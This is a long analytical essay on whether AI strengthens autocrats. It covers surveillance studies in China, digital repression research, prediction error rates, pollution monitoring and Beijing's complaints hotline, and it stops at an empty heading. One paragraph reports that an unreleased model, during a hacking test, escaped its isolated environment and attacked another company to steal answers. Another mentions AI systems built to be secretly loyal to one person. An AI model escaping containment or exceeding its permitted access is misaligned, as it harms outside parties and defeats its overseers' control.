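Rulers also have to worry about the people who work for them. A general who can win a war can also lead a coup, so dictators often promote loyal but mediocre people and end up with a state that governs badly. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. In the Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Autocrat* (2026), political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to offer rulers a way to escape this trade-off. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), Gunitsky explains that rulers could use AI to watch their officials more closely or to replace them.

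Software can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have their own interests. Officials may resist this monitoring. In China, local governments began abandoning a system called Zero Trust in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Replacing officials would avoid that fight. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, interrupted the evening news with a sign calling for an end to the war in Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are generated by AI. She was pleased that they need no salary and will never be arrested. They also will not protest on air as Ovsyannikova did. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more, which is close to what the UAE plans for its federal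 government.

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation will free rulers from people they cannot trust. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. These engineers can change which threats the software flags, or delay an alert for a few hours during a coup. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that abandoned the emperor Nero for a rival. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a related danger, in which someone builds an AI system that appears to respect the law but is secretly loyal to one person.

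The Russian government already seems to fear losing such people. When IT workers began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes. A regime may need only a few engineers to run a particular system, but it does not know in advance which ones, so it has to keep many more.

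Most autocracies cannot build the best AI systems and will have to rent them from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the data centre central to the UAE's AI plans. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, it shut off access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose security services relied on those models would have lost access to them for several weeks.

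Gunitsky points out that rulers have long hired foreign guards as protection against coups. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, the American founder of the security firm Blackwater, to raise a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. A foreign supplier can withdraw its service, but it is less likely than a general to want to rule.

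These objections show that a ruler would still depend on somebody, but automation could help the ruler. A few hundred well-paid engineers may be easier to keep loyal than hundreds of thousands of officials, and a ruler could have rival teams check each other's work. Models that anyone can download would reduce a foreign supplier's influence, though the ruler would still need chips. One AI researcher told Gunitsky that the systems would soon run themselves, which would remove the need even for engineers.

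An AI agent may also disobey on its own, doing things its owner would have forbidden, even if it isn't trying to rule a country. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in an isolated environment. According to Schneier, the model broke out and attacked another company to steal the answers.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes civil servants as a neglected source of democratic resilience. Politicians cannot fully observe what officials think and do, so officials can leak documents, work slowly or refuse to cooperate with an abuse of power. AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can now identify and punish many more officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and autocracies, and wants new laws to protect officials' autonomy.

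Elected leaders would also gain more control over government work. Schneier, in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, notes that new leaders usually struggle to make a large civil service do what they want. If an AI model does the same work, they only have to change its instructions. Voters may welcome that when officials are obstructing a policy the voters chose, and better monitoring could also catch officials who take bribes. But the same tools would expose an official who refuses to falsify an election result. In a country with weak courts and no free press, that official may be one of the few remaining checks on the ruler.

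Officials' refusals also affect the chance of revolt, because protests are more likely to succeed if the police or army will not attack protesters. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that rulers still depend on people to use force. A camera can identify a protester, but a police officer has to make the arrest and may shirk or disobey. For now, AI helps rulers much more with finding opponents than with arresting them.

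### A state that needs its people less

Even rulers who fear no revolt have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this dependence. According to the paper, people influence governments explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because governments need them. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

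If AI did most of the work, governments would get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They would then have less reason to keep people educated and productive. AI could also take over much of the work of soldiers and police, whom a ruler has to avoid antagonising because they might refuse orders or let someone else take power. If AI drafted and interpreted laws as well, citizens might find it harder to understand them or use them against the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to accept these changes partly because they fear falling behind rivals that adopt AI more fully.

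Workers would also lose bargaining power. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites the argument that the Arab Spring led to a democratic transition in Tunisia and not in Egypt because of differences in civil society. Tunisia had a powerful, independent trade union that pressed the new government to become democratic. A union has much less leverage if software can do its members' jobs. Tunisia's president has dismantled much of that democracy since 2021, so even a strong union is not a permanent safeguard.

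Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states because they receive large incomes without needing to tax their people heavily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on AI profits might become unresponsive to its people in the same way.

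Scholars disagree about how strongly oil affects democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 reply, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that greater reliance on oil did not make those countries more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only from around 1980, after many governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies.

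If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money, so the comparison with oil states is a poor fit for countries that import AI. If a bank in Kazakhstan replaces its clerks with American software, much of the profit goes abroad and Kazakhstan's government loses the tax on the clerks' wages. That government could become poorer and still need its remaining taxpayers. A government that owns data centres, or can tax a large AI industry at home, is more like an oil state.

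When Norway found its first major oil field in 1969, it already had competitive elections, independent courts and an effective tax system, so voters could decide what to do with the money. It has remained a democracy. One country cannot prove that political reform has to come first, but Norway's experience suggests that checks on government are safer if they exist before the new income arrives. A government that builds AI capability before political reform would receive the income before those checks are in place.

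Some oil states, such as the UAE and Kuwait, give citizens generous benefits but only limited power over their rulers. A government enriched by AI could likewise pay people well while ignoring their political demands. Citizens would then face the problem that Acemoglu and Robinson described, because the ruler could stop paying once citizens had no means of protest.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that people found new work after earlier waves of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and use the state to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that gain from AI could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

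Governments still need most of their workers. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate only a small share of jobs in poorer countries, though that share may grow as AI improves. But a ruler could gain an advantage by automating only the power stations, ports and police units where a strike or a refusal to follow orders would do the most damage.

People can keep a government's attention without being useful to it if they can vote out its leaders. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work and no military service, and they cost the state a lot of money, but politicians still try hard to please them because they vote. Citizens without competitive elections have influence only because the government needs their labour, taxes and military service, so they have the most to lose if AI makes these less necessary.

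## Does AI reduce unrest and keep regimes in power?

AI can take away a ruler's reason to reform only if it makes the ruler safer without reform. It could help police stop small protests from growing, help the government survive a crisis once protest has spread, or help it get through both without giving anyone new power to check it. Regime durability, meaning how long a set of rulers and their rules for holding power survive, is distinct from both protest and reform. Taiwan's governing party, for example, reformed by allowing a direct presidential election and kept power by winning it. A general who overthrows a president may end a regime without reforming anything.

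### Facial recognition and local unrest in China

The most detailed evidence concerns small-scale unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the technology then reduces it. The paper uses 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. About a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of leader, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. A search of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

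Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 extra episodes of unrest in a quarter (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest and the effect faded later, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

A booming city might have both more disputes and more money for technology, so timing alone does not show that unrest caused the police to buy AI. The economists therefore used the weather to help separate the effect of unrest from other causes. Suppose people in two cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one of them. If the police in the other city then buy more AI, the protest is probably the reason. The economists used a statistical procedure to find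 which combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere in China best predicted local unrest. Police also bought more AI after this predicted unrest. The published estimate is nearly twice the one from the simple comparison, but it depends on how the software randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24 standard deviations, close to the 0.20 from the simple comparison.

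Police had bought AI where unrest was common, so Beraja and colleagues could not measure its effect just by comparing places with a lot of AI and places with little. Instead, they tested whether weather that usually leads to more unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. The effect was about a quarter smaller for each standard deviation of police AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so local enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the result. Cameras alone made no difference either, but where police had bought both cameras and AI, the effect of the weather fell by more than half.

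The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. It also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, prefectures had more unrest when their combined stock of cameras and AI was larger, presumably because unrest had led them to buy more. The study is fairly good evidence that facial recognition dampens sudden flare-ups, but weaker evidence that it reduces total unrest.

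The companies also gained. After winning a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over two years, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, although the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time. The contracts also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export, from a very low base. Some of the gain may come from winning any government contract, not specifically a security one. When the economists compared these companies with others that won non-security contracts in similar places, and adjusted for the size of company and contract, the extra output fell to about four products and was no longer statistically significant. They consider that adjustment too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps.

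They conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because police pay for the technology and give companies footage to train it on. A government can therefore pursue control and industrial policy with the same contract, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell from the purchase which one it wanted.

### From a prefecture to a whole regime

These findings don't show whether AI has kept the Communist Party in power. The Party governed every prefecture throughout the study, so places where it fell could not be compared with places where it survived. The method also removes the effects of anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter, such as a recession or a split in the leadership, and such events are the most likely to bring a regime down. The Party probably has least reason to fear unrest that depends on whether it thunders. The economists say they do not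 think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Protest has also become more common in China since then. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than the 3,704 in 2024. The rise had slowed to 8% by the last quarter. Workers protested over unpaid wages more than ever. In the first half of 2026, Freedom House recorded more protests by small businesses than in any other period since 2022, probably because consumers were spending little.

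Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and elsewhere take the upward trend in protests as a sign that surveillance has not given the Party the control it wanted. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that censoring a complaint about unpaid wages does not get the worker paid. But protests could rise even if AI prevents some of them. If economic trouble would otherwise double the number of protests and police AI prevented a quarter of them, there would still be 50% more than before. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent.

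The Party may also care less about how many protests take place than about whether they join up, since local wage disputes do little harm to the leadership if workers in different towns never hear of each other. Freedom House examined 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, from the second half of 2025 and found that censors had removed two-thirds of them. Censors most often removed posts about petitioners, protests in Beijing or Xinjiang, and police using force.

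### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

Comparisons across countries can include regimes that fell or changed. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. Of these, 250 came from China and 215 from the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China. American surveillance AI did not go disproportionately to such governments, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technologies. The data come largely from public announcements, so they miss secret sales.

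For these governments, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest increased the chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI that year by 7–10 percentage points. They also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not rise, so the surveillance deals were probably not just a by-product of closer business ties. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest.

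Elections also became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute this to the imports. They suggest that a government that has decided to increase its control may buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of the same effort. If so, the countries that bought the technology would have become more repressive anyway, and their later history does not show what effect it had.

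### Digital repression and the fall of dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) directly tests whether technology helps dictatorships last. It scores each dictatorship from 2000 to 2017 on six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. Much of this repression needs no AI. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, scored higher than their technical ability would suggest, because cutting off the internet is easy.

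When a dictatorship raised its score by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of having a sizeable protest the following year fell by 4–6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Protest matters more to dictators than it used to. Protests ended 23% of the dictatorships that fell from 2001 to 2017, up from 16% between 1946 and 2000, while the share ended by coups dropped from about a third to about 9%.

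Dictatorships that increased digital repression also increased torture and political killings, perhaps because they had better information about whom to attack. In Egypt, hackers working for the government put spyware on dissidents' phones, and police then arrested at least 33 of the dissidents. This agrees with Xu's finding that surveillance led Chinese counties to arrest more activists.

Between countries, a one-point higher digital repression score went with a yearly risk of regime collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average risk of 3.7%. A regime with a 3.7% yearly risk has about a 31% chance of falling within a decade, compared with about 22% for a regime with a 2.4% yearly risk. But when Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, an increase in digital repression made almost no difference to their risk of collapse. Even the result between countries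 was no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods.

The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that strong regimes buy more technology. North Korea had the highest score and Saudi Arabia also scored high, but their regimes date from 1948 and 1927 and were durable long before anyone could censor social media. Tunisia's dictatorship was also among the four highest scorers, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Comparing each regime with itself over time removes the effect of its lasting strengths, and the apparent benefit disappears.

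The bias can also make surveillance technology look less useful than it is, if governments buy it when they are in trouble, as the export data suggest. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, too few to rule out a modest effect on regime survival. Digital repression probably made protests somewhat rarer, but nobody has shown that it made dictatorships last longer.

### Autocracy since then

Autocracy has spread while AI has been improving. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, scores political systems using the judgements of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41% of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9% in 2005. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and that 74% of people lived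 under autocratic rule. The share in 2005 was 50%. Much of that rise comes from V-Dem's judgement that India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, is now an autocracy.

These figures are poor evidence that AI strengthens autocrats. Six of the ten countries that the V-Dem Institute newly listed as becoming more autocratic are in Europe and North America, where elected leaders have mostly weakened courts, the press or parliaments. In the United States, V-Dem found the steepest decline in Congress's ability to constrain the president, and a president can ignore Congress without AI tools such as facial recognition.

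Technology may still matter more in such countries than in settled autocracies. China built its surveillance over decades on top of neighbourhood committees and local police stations that already watched people. Carrozza and colleagues argue that a government without such a network can now buy much of the same capability ready-made, so AI helps leaders who are still becoming autocrats more than it helps established ones. Frantz and colleagues studied only dictatorships, so their results cannot confirm or refute this.

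Street cameras do little to protect rulers from their own allies, but the political scientist José Kaire suggests that AI might help. In an interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) describes how Xi Jinping has promoted AI companies that share his priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If the new AI elite owes its success to Xi, he can depend less on the older elites who might remove him. Kaire says that nobody yet knows the extent of this shift.

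### The calibration dilemma

The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot search a whole population and pick out future opponents before they act, an ability that would make rulers much safer. They call the obstacle the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts risk needs a threshold above which it flags a person. If the threshold is low, police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, police miss real opponents.

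The problem is worst when opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate for both groups. Then

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Police who follow up every alarm will waste nearly all their time, and if they detain everyone the system flags, they will make thousands of enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this.

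The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. "99% accurate" is also a poor description of such a system, since one that never flagged anybody would be 99.999% accurate. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the ten correct ones, and a police force could investigate 110 people without much difficulty. Across all of China, the lower rate would produce around 140,000 false alarms, compared with 14 million at the higher rate.

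A government can cut the share of innocent people it wrongly flags to 0.01% by checking twice. If the first system wrongly flags 10,000 people, and a second system reviews them and wrongly flags 1%, 100 remain. The second check used to take an analyst hours per case. An AI model can now read a suspect's messages, travel records and bank statements for very little money, so computing power can help reduce these errors.

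| | Real threats flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two checks with unrelated errors | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The last row shows why easy review is not enough. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two systems that rely on the same bad records will often make the same ones. Repeated scanning also increases the number of false accusations. A system that scans everyone daily and wrongly flags a different 100 people each time will accuse 36,500 innocent people in a year.

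Bad records are common in autocracies because officials have reasons to falsify them. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their systems are. Central leaders can avoid some of this by analysing camera footage or phone data directly, but they would still have to decide what a future threat looks like, and their training examples would mostly be people whom local police had already chosen to arrest. Recognising a face is easier than predicting a threat because there is a correct answer to check against.

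People also change their behaviour once they know what the system detects. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and others use coded language or leave their phones at home. AI can probably learn new slang faster than human censors did. Even when evasion works, a group that meets without phones will struggle to gather a large crowd quickly, which may be enough for a ruler who cares only about preventing large protests.

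Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for narrower tasks, such as filtering predictable content or identifying someone already on file. Moscow's metro system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. Their argument is therefore compatible with the results from Chinese prefectures. Police there could have used facial recognition to identify people at one protest and warn them not to attend the next, without predicting anything about the general population.

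### When protest is no longer rare

More accurate surveillance does not make people less angry. If 100,000 people in a population of one million are ready to march, a 99% accurate system flags 99,000 of them and 9,000 others. More than nine in ten alarms are correct, but the police cannot arrest 99,000 people. As unrest spreads, a larger share of the alarms is correct, but surveillance can become less able to save the government.

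China's White Paper protests of November 2022 followed almost three years of the government's "zero-Covid" policy, which it enforced with lockdowns and health codes on people's phones. After a deadly fire in a locked-down city, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Some protesters called for political change. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some protesters.

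Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people rebel and then suddenly loosens it. They think the health codes contributed by quarantining people without explanation or a workable appeal. But people were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even with perfectly accurate codes. Besides the protests, a weak economy and a variant that lockdowns could hardly contain put pressure on the government. One of the world's most extensive surveillance systems did not prevent protests in several cities at once. It may have helped police find participants afterwards, and the protests did not resume on that scale.

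In Iran, AI surveillance failed to prevent an uprising. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

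Feldstein and Joshi cite Bangladesh and Nepal as places where young protesters with smartphones turned anger about nepotism into movements that forced leaders out. In Bangladesh in 2024, the army reportedly refused to keep shooting at protesters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled. Nepal's government blocked the main social media platforms a few days before the protests there, and the ban helped bring people onto the streets. Feldstein and Joshi also argue that activists in Hungary helped defeat a powerful incumbent at the polls by exposing corruption and reaching voters outside the state-controlled media.

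Feldstein and Joshi are not optimistic overall. They report that average digital repression rose between 2021 and 2025 and attribute much of the increase to AI, which lets security agencies search far more information, faster and at lower cost. As models become cheaper, poorer governments can afford them too. Their hopeful examples also owe more to phones and social media than to AI, and they come from Hungary and Nepal, where citizens could vote in competitive elections. People in China and Iran cannot. Still, cheap surveillance has not made protest rare. Mantoiu (2026) reports in *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* that people protested in more than 70 countries in 2025, and that some of those movements continued or returned the next year.

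### Surviving without reform

China and Iran both came through their crises without political reform. Iran's government relied on killing, while China's ended its lockdowns and kept all its power. Ending the lockdowns removed most marchers' main reason to march. It was also more credible than the promises of money that crowds distrust in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because the virus soon spread so widely that the government could hardly have brought the lockdowns back. It is not clear that AI made the difference in either country between refusing reform and granting it.

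The export data contain the only direct comparison of surveillance AI and later democratisation. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Beraja and colleagues warn that the sample is small. If the imports had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

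The two groups also differed politically. The heavy buyers were often already weakening elections, and governments doing that are unlikely to democratise soon, with or without cameras. A better test would use cases in which governments gained or lost the technology for reasons unrelated to their own politics. For example, if a foreign supplier suddenly cut off several similar regimes, researchers could see whether they made more concessions than regimes that kept their systems.

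## Smart cities and social governance: can AI do the work of independent checks?

A government that can stop protests may still not know what people are protesting about. Local officials rarely want to report their own failures, and without a free press, independent courts or elections, few others can safely report them. In 1958, at the start of China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain. Statisticians later revised the figure to about 200 million. By then the state had taken grain from villages based on the false reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The economist Amartya Sen argued that newspapers and opposition politicians make such a famine very unlikely, because they expose it early and threaten the government with defeat.

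The internet has helped less than one might expect. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained reports that a Chinese monitoring agency had written for senior officials about complaints people posted online. The agency's staff systematically left out allegations of corruption against lower-ranking officials and their political allies. Anyone could read the original posts, but leaders who relied on the reports would not have learned of the allegations.

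Sensors and AI might let leaders bypass such officials. Whether these tools can replace an independent check depends on who sees the data, who acts on them and who can contest the result. A newspaper that exposes a polluted river informs the public as well as the ruler, and an independent court can order the factory responsible to stop even if the ruler wants it kept open.

### Air pollution monitors

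The best evidence that a machine can do some of the work of independent checks comes from air pollution monitoring in China. Cities used to measure their own air and report the results to the central government, which judged them partly by their number of "blue-sky days", when pollution stayed below a set limit. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined the daily reports from 2001 to 2010. If a city reports honestly, days just above the limit should be about as common as days just below it. In about half of the cities, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) had a suspicious break at the limit. Cities tended to report doubtful figures on days when outsiders were least likely to notice.

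In the early 2010s the central government began automating the monitoring stations so that readings went straight to a national centre and city staff could no longer edit them first. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of relying on someone who knows more than you do and wants something different.

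The economists used news reports to find the date of automation in 123 cities with 654 stations, then compared reported pollution just before and just after that date, a method called regression discontinuity design. A station's new data link does not change emissions from factories or traffic, so a sudden jump in the readings on that date should come from the reporting. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump, so the air itself had probably not become dirtier.

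Reported PM10 rose by an average of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre after monitoring was automated, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The rise was about 30% of the new average, so a city whose automatic monitors read 94 would previously have reported about 66. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of cities but statistically significant in only 33 cities, because a single city's readings vary a lot with the weather. The study is therefore strong evidence of widespread underreporting but weaker evidence against any particular city. The new equipment might also have read higher than the old, but bad calibration would not have produced the break that Ghanem and Zhang found at the blue-sky limit, so at least some officials were probably falsifying the figures.

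People searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the monitors were automated, which suggests that false readings had kept some of them from protecting themselves. The monitors thus did part of what a free press does, and a city that already had one would have gained less from them. They are automation rather than AI, since they measure a known quantity and transmit it without learning or predicting anything.

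The monitors worked partly because the central government wanted accurate figures. It was about to punish cities that missed their pollution targets, and it could not do so fairly, or at all, with numbers the cities had made up. The monitors also worked because instruments could measure the pollution and satellites could roughly confirm the readings.

But the demand for honest data came partly from a source the government did not control. The American embassy in Beijing had published hourly air-quality readings from its own monitor since 2008, and they were often much worse than the official ones. In 2012 a Chinese deputy environment minister told foreign missions to stop publishing such figures. The government then met the demand with data from its own machines.

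Local officials also found ways to get around the automated monitors. In Xi'an in 2016, environmental officials stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors' air inlets to filter out dust, and a court later jailed them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper by economists in Boston and Shanghai, describes a subtler method. After the central government assigned outside companies to run the stations, local governments gave contracts to the companies monitoring them. Reported pollution then fell, as did the number of enforcement actions against polluting firms near the stations. Cleaner air could explain both declines, but not why they followed the contracts. Automation removed one way to cheat, but the central government has had to keep looking for others.

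### Beijing's complaints hotline

Much of what residents want from a city, such as a working lift or a quiet street, is hard to measure with instruments, so Beijing's government asks the residents. Anyone can call 12345, a non-emergency number, to complain. Since 2019, operators have sent each complaint to the sub-district or township responsible, which must deal with it by a deadline. Staff later call the resident to ask whether officials got in touch, whether they solved the problem and whether the resident is satisfied. The city uses the answers to score and rank its sub-districts every month, and a low rank can hurt an official's career.

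Earlier hotlines had less power. In fieldwork conducted between 2015 and 2017 and published by Sixth Tone, call centre operators in two northern Chinese cities described themselves as a "bridge" to the right department. They did not believe they could decide whether anyone would fix a caller's problem.

Beijing's 12345 hotline received 24.195 million petitions and complaints in 2024, more than one for every resident and 12.9% more than the year before, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025), which puts the resolution rate at 96.7%. The head of the city's data agency claims the rate was only 53% when the reform began, according to Wang's *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness* (2024). The city also uses AI and data analysis to find recurring problems before more people complain. The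 Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Pioneers Swift Response to Public Complaints* lists new lifts in old apartment blocks and better traffic lights among the results.

These figures come from the government that runs the hotline, and officials can improve them without solving more problems. Suppose 1,000 people complain and officials solve 700 of the problems. If officials persuade another 200 people to say their problems were solved, the resolution rate rises from 70% to 90%. Chinese media have described local staff pleading with callers for good ratings, and staff complaining that they lose points over demands no sub-district could meet. Nobody outside the city government can tell how much of the rise from 53% to 97% is real. The city could find out by sending inspectors unannounced to a random sample of cases that sub-districts had marked as resolved.

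Independent research suggests that ranking officials this way should make them more responsive. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their websites. About a third answered an ordinary request. Threatening to complain to higher authorities, a threat built into every call to Beijing's hotline, raised the share by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, about as much as threatening a protest.

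The hotline also makes it harder for agencies to blame each other. If a water pipe bursts under a housing estate, the sub-district may say the water company is responsible, and the company may say the estate is. In an article on the hotline, Wenzhao Li of Renmin University and co-authors argue that a shared digital record makes it much easier for leaders to check such claims, so agencies that used to pass problems to each other now cooperate under supervision. Li and co-authors call the platform a "political technology" and conclude that leaders also use it to enforce political compliance.

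The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) goes further and argues that the scores hold local officials accountable to citizens. This is only partly true, because callers can rate a sub-district but not the city's leaders, who decide which answers count and whom to punish. A complaint about a decision by those leaders, such as demolishing a neighbourhood, still goes to the sub-district, which did not make the decision and cannot reverse it.

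### Hangzhou's City Brain

Complaints reach officials after something has gone wrong, but Hangzhou, a city of more than ten million people in eastern China, wanted a system that could respond at once. In 2016 it began work on a traffic platform called City Brain with the Hangzhou-based technology company Alibaba. In 2015 the navigation company TomTom ranked the city's traffic fifth worst in China and 30th worst in the world, according to Shine's *Brainpower to tackle city traffic headache*.

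City Brain combines street video with data from AutoNavi, Alibaba's map service, and from traffic police accounts on social media. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* describes how the software identifies the causes of congestion and adjusts traffic lights across the city. The software also uses data from mobile networks and Wi-Fi sensors to estimate how many passengers are waiting, so that the city can send more buses or taxis.

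The people who run the system make the most precise claim about its results. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that cars drove 15.3% faster on roads where the system controlled the lights at 128 junctions, which would cut journey time by about 13%. An official of the city's public security bureau says in the same article that travel time halved, which must refer to a particular route or vehicle if both claims are true. China Daily (2018) relays a claim from Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, that emergency vehicles spent seven minutes less on each mission and that their "efficiency", which the article does not define, rose by 50%.

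Academic evidence is thinner. Guo and Leong's *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* finds that traffic improved on the pilot roads and that emergency services responded much faster, but that problems remained with data management and public trust. The case study cannot separate City Brain's effects from those of other changes, such as the limit on new car sales from 2014 and the metro lines that opened in the same years. Cities also tend to start pilots where traffic is worst, and traffic on such roads often improves a little anyway. A better test would switch the system on and off at random junctions on random days and compare journey times. This would cost little because the software already controls the lights.

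Even so, City Brain probably helps. The city's leaders, the police and drivers all want shorter journeys, and drivers can tell whether their trip to work has become faster, so the system needs little protection against officials who would hide the truth. Drivers cannot challenge how the city uses footage of them, but most lose nothing when a traffic light changes sooner.

In February 2020 the Chinese city of Hangzhou introduced a health code with Alibaba's payments affiliate, and other cities soon had their own versions. A green code on a person's phone allowed free movement, and a red one meant quarantine. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 bank depositors who were trying to recover frozen savings, to stop them from travelling or protesting. The story spread online, and the city's discipline commission punished five officials. The depositors had no quick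 way to appeal, and got relief because the case embarrassed the government.

### The grid and the Fengqiao experience

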